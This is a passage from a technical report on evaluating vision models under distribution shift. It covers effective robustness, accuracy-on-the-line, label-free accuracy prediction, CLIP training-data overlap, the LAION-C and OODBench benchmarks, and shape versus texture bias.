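VIS-WM's 10-point lead in Two-Room shrank to 2 points, and its 7-point deficit in Reacher disappeared. The new scores had spreads of 3 to 5 points, so none of the remaining differences is convincing. Some of the original gaps may have had another cause, since the LeWM scores for the usual seed in this table come from earlier publications.

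The usual seed also made Push-T look easier. With goals 50 steps away instead of the standard 25, LeWM scored 57% on the usual seed but 44% on fresh seeds, and VIS-WM scored 62% and 48%. Researchers who test the original condition on one seed and the shifted condition on another could mistake such a difference for an effect of the shift. They can avoid this by running both conditions from the same starts and goals, over several seeds.

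### Accuracy on the line

Even with plenty of test images, a high OOD score may only reflect a model that is more accurate everywhere. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated the two. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and fitted a curve β that predicts OOD accuracy from in-distribution accuracy for ordinarily trained models. Effective robustness is the residual, the amount by which a model beats that prediction:

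effective robustness = S₁ − β(S₀).

Effective robustness is how much better a model performs under a shift than its in-distribution accuracy would predict. If ordinary models with 80% in-distribution accuracy typically score 65% under a shift, a model with the same in-distribution accuracy that scores 70% has an effective robustness of 5 points. In 2020, most models had little effective robustness on naturally occurring shifts, including many that resisted synthetic corruptions. The main exceptions were trained on larger and more varied data. CLIP has since shown much larger gains.

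The baseline is useful because it is often very regular. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, plotted in-distribution against OOD accuracy for many models on object photographs, satellite images, wildlife pictures and a task of estimating an object's pose. The points often fell near a straight line after a probit transform, which replaces each accuracy with the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. With Φ⁻¹ for this transform, the line is

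Φ⁻¹(S₁) = m Φ⁻¹(S₀) + k.

The probit transform spreads out accuracies near 100%, where a gain of one point removes a large share of the remaining errors. On a line with slope m = 1 and intercept k = −0.5, a model with 84.1% in-distribution accuracy should score 69.1% under shift, and one with 97.7% should score 93.3%. The drop shrinks from 15.0 to 4.4 points, although both models lie on the line and so have no effective robustness.

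Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory for why such lines arise. Suppose there are two equally common classes, with images represented by points scattered around μ for one class and −μ for the other, and noise of size σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights w chooses a class by the sign of w·x, and its accuracy is

S₀ = Φ(w·μ / (σ‖w‖)).

Now let the shift multiply the separation of the classes by α and the noise by γ. The expression inside the brackets is multiplied by α/γ for every choice of w, so

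Φ⁻¹(S₁) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(S₀).

All linear classifiers then lie on one line, whichever features they use, provided the noise grows equally in all directions. If it grows in only some directions, two classifiers with the same in-distribution accuracy can score differently under shift, depending on how heavily they rely on the affected features.

### Where the line fails

Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy for some synthetic corruptions and for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) found sets of models in which higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy on several datasets, including Camelyon17. They argue that earlier surveys could miss this pattern because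 researchers who keep only the models with the best in-distribution scores discard those that score lower but transfer better.

Coloured MNIST, the digit dataset described earlier, shows how the relation can reverse. Consider a model that follows colour in a share c of the images where colour and digit point to different answers, and follows the digit in the rest. From the probabilities in the dataset's recipe, its expected accuracies are

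S₀ = 0.75 + 0.10c and S₁ = 0.75 − 0.65c.

Each point of in-distribution accuracy gained by relying on colour therefore lowers accuracy under shift by 6.5 points. Models with different values of c lie on a straight line that slopes steeply downwards. Among models that all ignore colour but differ in how well they read digits, the two accuracies would rise together, because better digit reading helps in both conditions.

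*Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data can also produce a negative relation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy. A model that fits those labels exactly has to use nuisance features, which carry no real information about the class. This may do little harm on familiar data, but it causes errors when the shift changes those features. Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the OOD error of a linear classifier of this kind and show the effect on synthetic and real data. More training data did not fix the problem and sometimes made it worse.

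These studies suggest that whether OOD accuracy rises or falls with in-distribution accuracy depends on why some models score higher in-distribution. OOD accuracy rises if the better models make better use of features that remain valid under the shift, but it can fall if they gain from a shortcut or fit mislabelled examples through nuisance features. A line fitted to ordinary models under one shift is therefore weak evidence about another shift, or about models trained differently. Anyone who can label a modest sample from the new conditions can check the relation directly.

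### Two meanings of "effective robustness"

Some researchers use "effective robustness" to mean a different quantity. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) defines it as OOD accuracy divided by in-distribution accuracy, which is called retention in this report. He notes that this conflicts with the definition of Taori and colleagues, who use the term for a residual.

Retention and the residual can move in opposite directions. On the example line above, both models have a residual of zero, but retention is 0.82 for the model with 84.1% in-distribution accuracy and 0.95 for the one with 97.7%. If the more accurate model scored 92.0% under shift instead of 93.3%, its residual would be −1.3 points, but its retention would be 0.94, still higher than the other model's.

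In Ponnock's experiments, two definitions of effective robustness gave opposite trends. He trained small image classifiers to copy a pretrained network's attention maps, which show the parts of an image the network uses, and compared them with classifiers fine-tuned from the same network. Across 15 runs of the copying method and its variants, retention rose with the number of training epochs, or passes through the data (r = 0.978), but the trend under the residual definition was negative. The phrase "effective robustness increased with training" is therefore ambiguous unless the definition is given.

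Differences in training length also distorted the comparison between the two methods. An automatic rule ended training when accuracy seemed to level off, which stopped three copying runs that differed only in their random seed after about 145, 220 and 290 epochs. Their average retention over four shifted test sets was 0.437, 0.459 and 0.478, against 0.491 to 0.496 for the fine-tuned classifiers. When Ponnock let all three runs finish, they reached 0.490, 0.490 and 0.485, and most of the gap disappeared.

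Comparing models at the same in-distribution accuracy avoids the conflict between the definitions. The denominator of the ratio and the prediction β(S₀) are then the same for every model, so both measures rank the models by their OOD scores.

### Predicting OOD accuracy without labels

All these measures require correct answers for the shifted images. A hospital with a new scanner may have thousands of images from it and no labels. *ODP-Bench* covers ten methods of predicting accuracy in this situation, with 1,444 trained models and 29 test sets, two of which contain text instead of images. Two of the more successful methods work as follows:

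- **Average thresholded confidence (ATC)** uses labelled familiar images to find a confidence threshold such that the share of images above it matches the model's accuracy. The share of new images above the same threshold is the predicted accuracy.
- **Agreement** compares how often pairs of models give the same answer. Where accuracy follows a line from familiar to new conditions, agreement often follows the same line, and measuring agreement requires no labels.

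Yu and colleagues scored each method by Spearman's rank correlation between its predictions and the models' true accuracies. A value of 1 means the method put the models in the right order, and −1 means it reversed the order. They counted a method as effective on a test set if the correlation exceeded 0.7.

| Test set | Kind of shift | ATC | Agreement | Effective methods, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
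| CIFAR-10-C | corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ | background | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | newly collected photographs | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| ImageNet-C | corruption | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4 |
| Camelyon17 | different hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Waterbirds | spurious correlation with background | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |
| CelebA | spurious correlation with sex | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |

Yu and colleagues found nine methods effective on the photographs of NICO++, but only four on ImageNet-C and two on a smaller corrupted set, TinyImageNet-C. These results are more mixed than their conclusion that current methods do well on synthetic corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts. The reversed ranking by Agreement on Camelyon17 fits the earlier evidence that accuracy does not follow the usual line on that dataset.

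The failures seem to be tied more closely to spurious correlations than to whether the images are synthetic or natural. At most one method was effective on Waterbirds, CelebA or CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. Yu and colleagues suggest that models are confidently wrong on groups that break the spurious correlation. For example, a CelebA classifier that associates blond hair with women can label a blond man as not blond with high confidence, and a method based on confidence then treats that prediction as probably correct. They also tested five methods on single categories of PACS, where there was no such spurious correlation, and the methods' average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79. This supports their explanation but does not prove it, because PACS differs from the other datasets in many other ways.

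Researchers can also use measures computed on familiar images to choose among versions of one model saved during training. Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, measured how a network arranges such images internally. Their main measure had a rank correlation of −0.88 with accuracy under shift, but the average size of the network's features had a slightly stronger correlation, at −0.91. Such correlations are easier to obtain within one training run, because any quantity that changes steadily will correlate with accuracy if accuracy keeps rising.

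Rank correlation also ignores the size of the errors. A method that predicts accuracies of 90%, 85% and 80% for three models whose true accuracies are 60%, 50% and 40% has a perfect rank correlation of 1. It would help the hospital choose the best of the three, but the 90% prediction would also suggest that the model was safe to use.

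## Are these tests still unfamiliar to models trained on web-scale data?

A score under shift measures generalisation only if the changed condition was absent or rare in training. This was a fair assumption for drawings and paintings when models were trained on ImageNet, because nearly all of its training images are photographs. Newer models learn from hundreds of millions of images copied from the web, including sketches, night scenes and blurred snapshots. If such a model does well on sketches, it may be good at handling new styles, or it may have trained on many sketches.

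### CLIP's unusual robustness

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images. Training moves each image's encoding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a picture zero-shot, a program encodes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose encoding is closest to the picture's.

One version of CLIP scored 63.4% on ImageNet's validation photographs and 42.3% on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings of the same classes. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) estimate that an ImageNet-trained model with 68.3% on the photographs would score about 14% on the sketches. CLIP scored lower than that model on the photographs but about 28 points higher on the sketches, so its effective robustness, the excess over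 what in-distribution accuracy predicts, was at least 28 points.

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues found that models trained on the same data had similar effective robustness even when their architectures and training objectives differed. The size of the dataset and the use of captions also mattered little, which left the make-up of the training data as the main cause of CLIP's robustness. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues point out in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) that Fang and colleagues did not say which property of the data was responsible. Web images are more varied than ImageNet, which could teach a model more general features, but they also include more pictures that resemble the test images.

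### Removing close matches

OpenAI has not published CLIP's training images, so later experiments used LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million captioned web images. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared LAION-400M with the test sets. They measured the similarity of two images by the cosine of the angle between their CLIP encodings, which is 1 for identical images. About 3.1% of the test sketches had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had one in ImageNet. A CLIP model trained on LAION named 35% of sketches correctly when the nearest training image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% when the similarity was close to 1.

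This correlation does not prove that the similar images caused the success, since common, clearly drawn objects may be both easier to name and more likely to have a close match. The researchers therefore deleted the close matches and trained again. For each test image t, they deleted every web image x that was closer to t than anything in ImageNet's training set:

delete x if s(t, x) > max s(t, z), taken over all ImageNet training images z.

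The starting set contained ImageNet's training images and about 200 million LAION images, counted after duplicates within LAION were removed. After further images were removed, the remaining web images were no more similar to the test than ImageNet was.

For ImageNet-Sketch, the rule deleted 8.3 million images, and accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. For ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, it deleted 5.7 million, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. The model trained without close matches to the sketches still scored about 31 points above the 14% expected of an ImageNet-trained model, so close matches explained only about 5 points of the original 36-point lead.

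However, the rule left other drawings in the training set. It might delete a sketch of a dog that resembled a test sketch but keep sketches of cats, cars and chairs. Even after the team deleted close matches to six test sets at once, at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, according to the later count by Mayilvahanan and colleagues.

### Removing a whole style

In 2024, Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore tried to remove every rendition. They labelled 19,000 LAION images and 12,000 test images by hand. They classed images with fine surface texture as natural and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions. Collages, pictures of text and other unclear cases went into an "ambiguous" class.

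They trained classifiers on 13,000 of the LAION labels and set the confidence threshold high enough that 98% of the accepted images in a validation sample were correct. This also discarded more than half of the natural images, but left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They then trained new CLIP models on sets of equal size and tested them on the standard test sets with images of the wrong style removed.

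| 57 million training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training set contained none. Replacing some natural images with renditions restored that accuracy and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. Both training sets lacked ambiguous images, so the missing renditions probably caused the drop. The relative drop was about the same whether models trained on 4 million or 57 million images.

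The 17.8% may even be slightly too high, because some drawings probably remained in the training set. On a separate sample, only 95% of the images the classifier accepted as natural were natural.

### Where the two accounts agree

Both experiments support Fang and colleagues' conclusion that the training data matter, and the two results are compatible. Deleting the whole style removes most of CLIP's advantage, but deleting only the closest sketches removes little of it because the model can still learn the style from other drawings. CLIP seems to cope well with new combinations of a familiar style and a familiar object, and much less well with a style that was missing from training.

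Mayilvahanan and colleagues describe the apparent generalisation of web-trained models as an illusion. The evidence on renditions largely supports them, but two of their own results suggest that "illusion" is too strong. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance in tests with hundreds of classes, so the model transferred something from photographs to drawings. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

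Renditions do not explain CLIP's results on unusual photographs either. On ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet (objects in odd positions and views) and ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because an older network got them wrong), the model trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as the model trained on mixed web images. In the 2023 experiment, deleting training images that closely matched each of these sets changed accuracy on that set by less than half a point. The web may still have supplied many photographs with similar angles or settings, which neither filter removed. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect other kinds of shift to behave like renditions, but they did not test this by removing, for example, all night photographs.

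### LAION-C: distortions that should be rare online

Filtering requires training a new model for each condition, which is impractical for outsiders who want to test a finished commercial system. They need test images that are unlikely to have been in anyone's training data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, tried to make such images with six artificial distortions:

- mosaic, which rebuilds the picture from small photographs of similar colour;
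- glitched, which shifts strips of the picture and its colour channels;
- vertical lines, which redraws the picture as bent line segments;
- geometric shapes, which covers it with overlapping figures;
- stickers, which covers it with patches of other images;
- luminance checkerboard, which brightens and darkens alternate squares.

Each distortion has five strengths. The team grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, and chose 273 validation images for each category. This gives 4,368 images per condition and about 131,000 in total.

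Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C's images are less familiar to models than those in ImageNet-C, the older set of blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted photographs. They easily found web images in LAION that resembled ImageNet-C's corruptions. Models also scored lower on LAION-C than on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C. Finally, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of two sets of image encodings, was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

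The lower scores are the weakest of the three pieces of evidence because they were partly a design choice. The team chose distortions that models found hard and set the highest strength so that either people or a standard network could only guess. Examples found by searching show that a corruption exists online, but not how common it is. CLIP's rapid loss of accuracy on noisy digits, described earlier, hints that some kinds of noise may be rare in web images. The FID result is better evidence, although a strong distortion can change an image's encoding a lot for reasons other than rarity.

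A distorted picture may also be hard because too little of the object is left to see. To test this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large network, pretrained on LAION, on more than 336,000 images with the same six distortions.

| Distortion | Before extra training | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
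| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |

The average rose from 57.2% to 87.7%, so the distorted images contained enough information for much better answers. The 30-point gap is only a rough estimate of how much unfamiliarity lowered this network's score because, as the researchers note, the extra training may have taught the network to use cues peculiar to these distortions. The gap ranged from about 10 points for the checkerboard to 43 for stickers, so distortions absent from web data vary widely in difficulty.

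### People and models on LAION-C

Nineteen students also classified distorted images in a dark laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, with a cash bonus for good results. They gave 11,400 answers in total.

For each condition, Li and colleagues compared the best person with the best of 58 vision models. The two were close on mosaic, glitched and vertical-line images, but people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. The best model was far ahead on stickers, geometric shapes and the checkerboard. In 2018, by contrast, people clearly outperformed the best networks on distorted images.

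Comparing the best performers can mislead because the top score in a small sample is partly luck. All participants together gave an average of 380 answers per condition, whereas each model classified 4,368 images. Luck therefore probably raised the best human score more than the best model score, and it cannot explain the models' large leads. However, the time limit may have held people back, and the models had trained on ImageNet photographs of the same classes.

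The models also made different mistakes from people. Error consistency measures how far two observers agree on which images they get right or wrong, beyond the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two independent observers who are each right on 80% of images will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of them. If they agree on 80% instead, κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38. On LAION-C, κ between people and the models ranged from 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues suggest that the models use cues that people do not, probably including the background. High accuracy on these distortions is therefore evidence of robustness, but not of human-like vision.

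### OODBench: letting models choose the images

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary photographs instead of artificial distortions. It starts with images whose objects people had already labelled, from two collections of everyday scenes (COCO and LVIS) and two of street scenes (nuScenes and Cityscapes). It then uses two reference models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to find labelled objects that fit their pictures poorly.

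The method relies on a property of models trained to match images with captions. If training were perfect, the matching score S for an image x and a caption c would be

S(x, c) = τ log [p(c|x) / p(c)] + b(x),

where τ is a constant and b depends only on the image. The logarithm is large when the caption is much more likely for this image than for images in general. A reference model flags a labelled object if its score is below 0.05 or if some other category scores higher. Objects flagged by both models form the hard set, and those flagged by only one form the simple set. After spot checks by people, the benchmark has about 18,000 hard and 22,000 simple questions.

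Each object appears in two questions, whether the image contains it and whether the image does not contain it, so always answering "yes" scores 50%. The comparison set contains the image-category pairs that neither reference model flagged. The table gives accuracy for six of the ten vision-language models the team tested.

| Model | Comparison set | Simple set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
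| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% |

All ten models lost between 21 and 34 points on the hard set. Guessing would score 50%, and GPT-4o kept only 36% of its margin above that. Qwen2.5-VL did better on the hard set than on the simple one, although Lin and colleagues describe the decline as consistent across models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard set to 73.5% but lowered GPT-4o's on the comparison set to 78.1%.

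### Is OODBench circular?

Selecting objects that two models match poorly makes low scores likely for any model with similar weaknesses. Some of the tested models, including LLaVA-NeXT, even use a CLIP encoder. The drop still shows that models from different developers tend to fail on the same objects, but its size depends on how the objects were selected.

Lin and colleagues checked this by replacing CLIP and BLIP-2 with two other reference models, GroupViT and LiT, on the COCO images. Accuracy changed little for four tested models, rising from 78.7% to 80.2% for Qwen2-VL, from 66.2% to 68.2% for InternVL2 and from 73.7% to 75.9% for GPT-4o, and staying at 67.0% for Gemini. The result therefore does not depend on CLIP and BLIP-2 in particular, but it may still depend on the general approach, because GroupViT and LiT also learned by matching images with text and could share the same weaknesses.

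The choice of settings is more clearly circular, because the team used low accuracy to help choose them and then reported low accuracy as a finding. The team tried one to four reference models and kept two, the number at which the tested models mostly scored lowest, reasoning that this selection best matched what was unfamiliar to those models. They chose the 0.05 threshold partly because it gave the largest gap between the simple and hard sets for Llama-3.2-Vision, one of the ten models in the results.

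Selection by disagreement can also concentrate labelling errors. Suppose 2% of 10,000 labels are wrong, and the reference models flag 90% of the wrong labels and 15% of the correct ones. They will flag 180 wrong labels and 1,470 correct ones, so about 11% of the selected labels will be wrong, and even a perfect model will appear to fail on them. The spot checks should remove some of these errors. Human scores would show how many objects people can recognise, but the main results compare models only with each other.

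Lin and colleagues also looked for evidence that does not depend on test scores. They applied the same selection to COCO's training images and searched the training text of 50 open models for mentions of the selected objects. For 49 of the models, they could be confident that the text mentioned at most 5% of these objects. However, all 50 models had trained on COCO data, so the objects appeared in the same kind of photograph as the training images, and often in the training images themselves.

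OODBench therefore tests something narrower than its name suggests. By its own definition, it selects objects that are not the main subject of a picture or that have an unusual form. A handbag at the edge of a street scene may be easy to overlook without being rare, so under this report's definition it is a difficult in-distribution case. A bicycle bent out of shape could be out-of-distribution. The overall score combines both kinds of case.

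OODBench appeared in February 2026, but the model versions it tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and the models in LAION-C are no newer. Their scores therefore don't show how well systems released in 2026 perform. Both benchmarks are now public, so anyone testing a newer model also has to ask whether its training data included these images or others made in the same way.

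## What happens to recognition when colour, texture or lighting changes?

A model can recognise a cat in a photograph from several clues, including its outline, fur, colour and details such as the eyes. Changing the colour, texture or lighting alters some of these clues and leaves others intact, so the model's accuracy after the change depends on which clues it learned to use.

### Shape against texture

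In 2019, Geirhos and others tested whether people and convolutional networks rely more on shape or texture to recognise objects. They made cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. These images have no single correct answer, so the chosen category shows which cue had more influence. People reliably classified the images by shape, whereas convolutional networks trained on ImageNet often classified them by texture, a tendency researchers call texture bias.

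In Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a neuroscientist who took no part in the experiment, explains why networks favour texture over shape. Far more pixels carry information about an object's texture than lie on its boundary. In a square object 100 pixels wide, for example, only 396 of the 10,000 pixels are on the edge. The first steps of a network also detect small local features, which make up texture.

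The usual measure counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Texture bias is the share of texture answers among trials in which a network named either the shape or the texture, and shape bias is the remaining share. Both measures leave out trials in which the network named neither. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) reports results for five high-performing networks on cue-conflict images made from 3D models. When only the outline showed the shape, the networks named the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%, which gives a texture bias of 44%. They named neither in the other 38% of trials.

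People named the shape correctly in 87% of trials and the texture in 56%. The researchers told people, but not the networks, which cue to name, so these figures measure how well people can read each cue rather than which one they prefer. This difference does not explain the whole gap between people and networks, because people's accuracy on shape alone was higher than the networks' shape and texture answers combined (61%).

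### Outlines and the arrangement of parts

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), Baker, Lu and colleagues tested whether a network used shape by filling the silhouettes of objects with textures from other objects. Shape seemed to have some influence on how the network classified manufactured objects, but little or none on how it classified animals.

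A network that correctly identifies a silhouette may be using only part of the outline, such as the curve of a rabbit's ear. *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception* (Baker and Elder, 2022) tested this with a second version of a set of animal silhouettes, which kept the local features of each outline but disrupted their arrangement. A viewer who relies on the arrangement should do much worse on the second version, while one who relies on separate pieces should do about as well on both. Baker and Elder concluded that networks do not reproduce people's sensitivity to the arrangement.

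### People and more than 200 networks in 2026

In September 2026, the journal *iScience* published a much broader comparison by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He of New York University and their colleagues. According to the Austrian newspaper Krone, they compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs and training methods. They altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories in several ways:

- plain black silhouettes, which keep the outline and remove everything inside it;
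- isolated textures, such as fur with no visible outline;
- many small objects packed together to fill the picture, which keeps the inner details but destroys the overall outline.

No network fully reproduced the human pattern of results across these conditions. The networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone.

In a follow-up experiment, the team filled the outlines of objects and animals with small crosses. People could still name the objects easily, but most of the models failed, labelling cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window screens, chain mail or nematodes (a type of worm). All four labels are ImageNet categories, so these models' answers were probably limited to ImageNet's fixed list of 1,000. "Chain mail" is a reasonable description of a surface covered in crosses, and researchers cannot tell a classifier with a fixed list to ignore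 the filling. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the pattern outweighed the outline, but weaker evidence that the networks had no information about the outline at all. The plain silhouettes avoid this problem because they contain no competing pattern.

Models trained on images with text matched people's accuracy patterns much more closely than conventional image classifiers did. They lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue. The advantage may come from the images rather than the text, since such models usually train on larger and more varied image collections. In the work on CLIP described earlier, Fang and colleagues found that captions contributed little to robustness when the training images were the same.

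Krone's report relates the results to driving and robotics, because people rely on the rough silhouette in fog, at dusk or when something blocks the view. But the silhouettes in the experiment were solid black, while an object at dusk often has a faint, noisy outline. A network that learned to name clean silhouettes might not recognise a pedestrian in poor light.

### The dispute over texture bias

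*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) challenges the 2019 conclusion. The researchers suppressed one kind of information at a time, rather than putting two cues in conflict, and examined how much the models relied on it. For example, turning a photograph grey removes its colour but keeps its outline. Models for everyday photographs relied mainly on shape and medical-imaging models on colour, while remote-sensing models, which use satellite and aerial images, relied more on texture.

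This result is compatible with the silhouette experiments, because "shape" covers both small details and the whole outline. If a network recognised cats by the shapes of their eyes, noses and whiskers, its accuracy would fall sharply when an edit destroyed those shapes, so a suppression test would show that it relied on shape. It would still fail on a black silhouette, which has no eyes or whiskers. It might also classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, since the new texture obscures the details it needs.

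*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) proposes that robust vision needs both local texture and the overall arrangement of parts. On this view, a high shape bias is a poor goal in itself, because a network can raise it by getting worse at recognising texture. If a network's texture answers fall from 27% to 10% while its shape answers stay at 35%, its shape bias rises from 56% to 78%.

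Researchers also disagree about the remedy. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, argues that texture bias in purely feed-forward convolutional networks comes from their architecture, and that more data or augmentation will not remove it. These networks pass information in one direction through layers of small filters. Kayyam calls for designs that combine information from the whole image and represent relations between its parts.

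Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2026) place more weight on training. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, they present a sequence of training images modelled on how human sight develops, and claim that it produces robust, shape-based vision. If this works in an ordinary convolutional network, it is evidence against Kayyam's position. Neither side appears to have solved the problem yet, since the networks in the 2026 *iScience* comparison varied in both architecture and training and none fully matched people.

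### Recolouring, tinting and relighting

Tests of "colour" or "lighting" may change quite different things. A simple model of a photograph helps to separate them. For each colour channel k (red, green or blue) at position x,

I_k(x) = R_k(x) L_k(x),

where I is the recorded brightness, R is the share of light that the surface reflects and L is the light that reaches it.

Recolouring an object changes the reflectance R in one part of the picture, as when someone repaints a car. Tinting multiplies each colour channel of the image I by its own constant across the whole image, as when a camera's white balance is wrong. Relighting changes the lighting L, which may vary across the image.

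Tinting an image, which multiplies its red, green and blue values by fixed amounts, imitates a change in lighting only when one light reaches the whole scene evenly. Suppose a red surface reflects 80% of red light and 20% of green and blue. Under a bluish lamp that supplies 50% red, 70% green and 100% blue, the camera records 40%, 14% and 20%. Multiplying the original picture's colour values by the lamp's three percentages gives the same result. If daylight from a window reaches one side of the room and the lamp reaches the other, no single set of multipliers can reproduce the lighting on both sides.

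Changing the direction of a light has a more complicated effect. The light that a matt surface receives from a distant lamp is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the lamp's direction and the perpendicular to the surface, so a surface turned 60 degrees away from the lamp receives half as much light as one facing it directly. When the lamp moves, one side of a box brightens, another darkens, and the shadow falls elsewhere. The outline of the box stays the same, but the picture contains new edges that a network could mistake for parts of an object.

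Many image editors offer hue rotation, which moves every colour the same distance around the colour wheel. It can make a red apple green and a green leaf blue in the same picture. Hue rotation moves values between colour channels, whereas a coloured lamp only makes each channel stronger or weaker. A model's accuracy after hue rotation is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy under street lamps.

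For a vision-language model, the correct response also depends on the question. If an editor turns a red car blue, the answer to "What colour is the car?" should change, but the answer to "How many cars are there?" should not. A strict test of the counting question counts a model as correct only if it answers correctly for every version of the image. This strict score can be low even when recolouring has not reduced average accuracy. A model with 80% accuracy on each of four versions would score 80% if it always failed on the same pictures, but only 41% (0.8⁴) if its errors were independent across versions.

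### Why a darkened photograph is not a night photograph

Darkening a photograph on a computer scales down the signal and its noise together. A camera in the dark collects less light to begin with, which makes the noise larger relative to the signal. If a pixel collects N units of light on average, random arrival alone produces noise of about √N. The electronics add further noise of size r, so

signal-to-noise ratio = N / √(N + r²).

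Take r = 5 and compare a pixel in daylight with the same pixel under one hundredth of the light.

| | Signal | Noise | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight photograph | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Daylight photograph, darkened by computer | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Photograph taken in the dark | 100 | 11 | 9 |

Suppose a dark stripe on an animal reflects 5% less light than the fur beside it. In daylight the difference is 500 units, five times the noise in one pixel. In the dark the difference is 5 units, less than half the noise. Raising the camera's sensitivity brightens the picture but amplifies the noise along with the stripe.

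Darkening an image digitally by an extreme amount loses some detail, because ordinary image files store only 256 brightness levels per channel. Dividing the values by 100 and rounding them leaves at most four levels. This merges similar shades into flat patches, whereas sensor noise adds random speckles, so a network that can handle one effect may not handle the other.

Cameras also compensate for darkness in ways that alter the image. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs moving objects. A wider aperture also collects more light but leaves less of the scene in focus. Noise-reduction software averages neighbouring pixels, which removes fine texture along with the speckles. A network that relies on the texture of fur or fabric may therefore lose its main cue, even if the picture looks clean and bright to a person. Night scenes also have different light sources, such as headlamps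 that overexpose parts of the image and shop signs that colour only part of a street.

In the NICO++ experiments described earlier, which used real photographs, a network lost about 17 points of accuracy when dim scenes were unfamiliar to it. The photographs also differed in subject and setting, so lighting may not explain the whole drop. In the 2026 comparison of systems for working out a camera's path, DROID-SLAM did better under artificial changes to brightness and contrast, while DPVO did better on a real evening drive. Tests with artificial changes may therefore not predict how well a system handles real changes in lighting.

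A convincing simulation of low light has to reduce the light before it adds noise. It scales down the image, using the sensor's raw measurements if they are available, adds random noise to match the new light level, and then applies the camera's usual processing. This reproduces the loss of detail better than simply darkening the image, but the shadows and light sources are still those of the daytime scene.

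### Training models to cope with new colours

Colour augmentation randomly changes the colours of training images but keeps their labels. The network is trained on the same car in red, green and blue, so colour no longer helps it to recognise cars. Removing colour has a similar purpose. On the Coloured MNIST test, the greyscale network did far better than the ordinary one. The gain was so large because the designers made colour a better guide to the label than the digit's shape in training, then reversed the link between colour and label in the test. The result therefore doesn't show how much removing colour would help on ordinary photographs.

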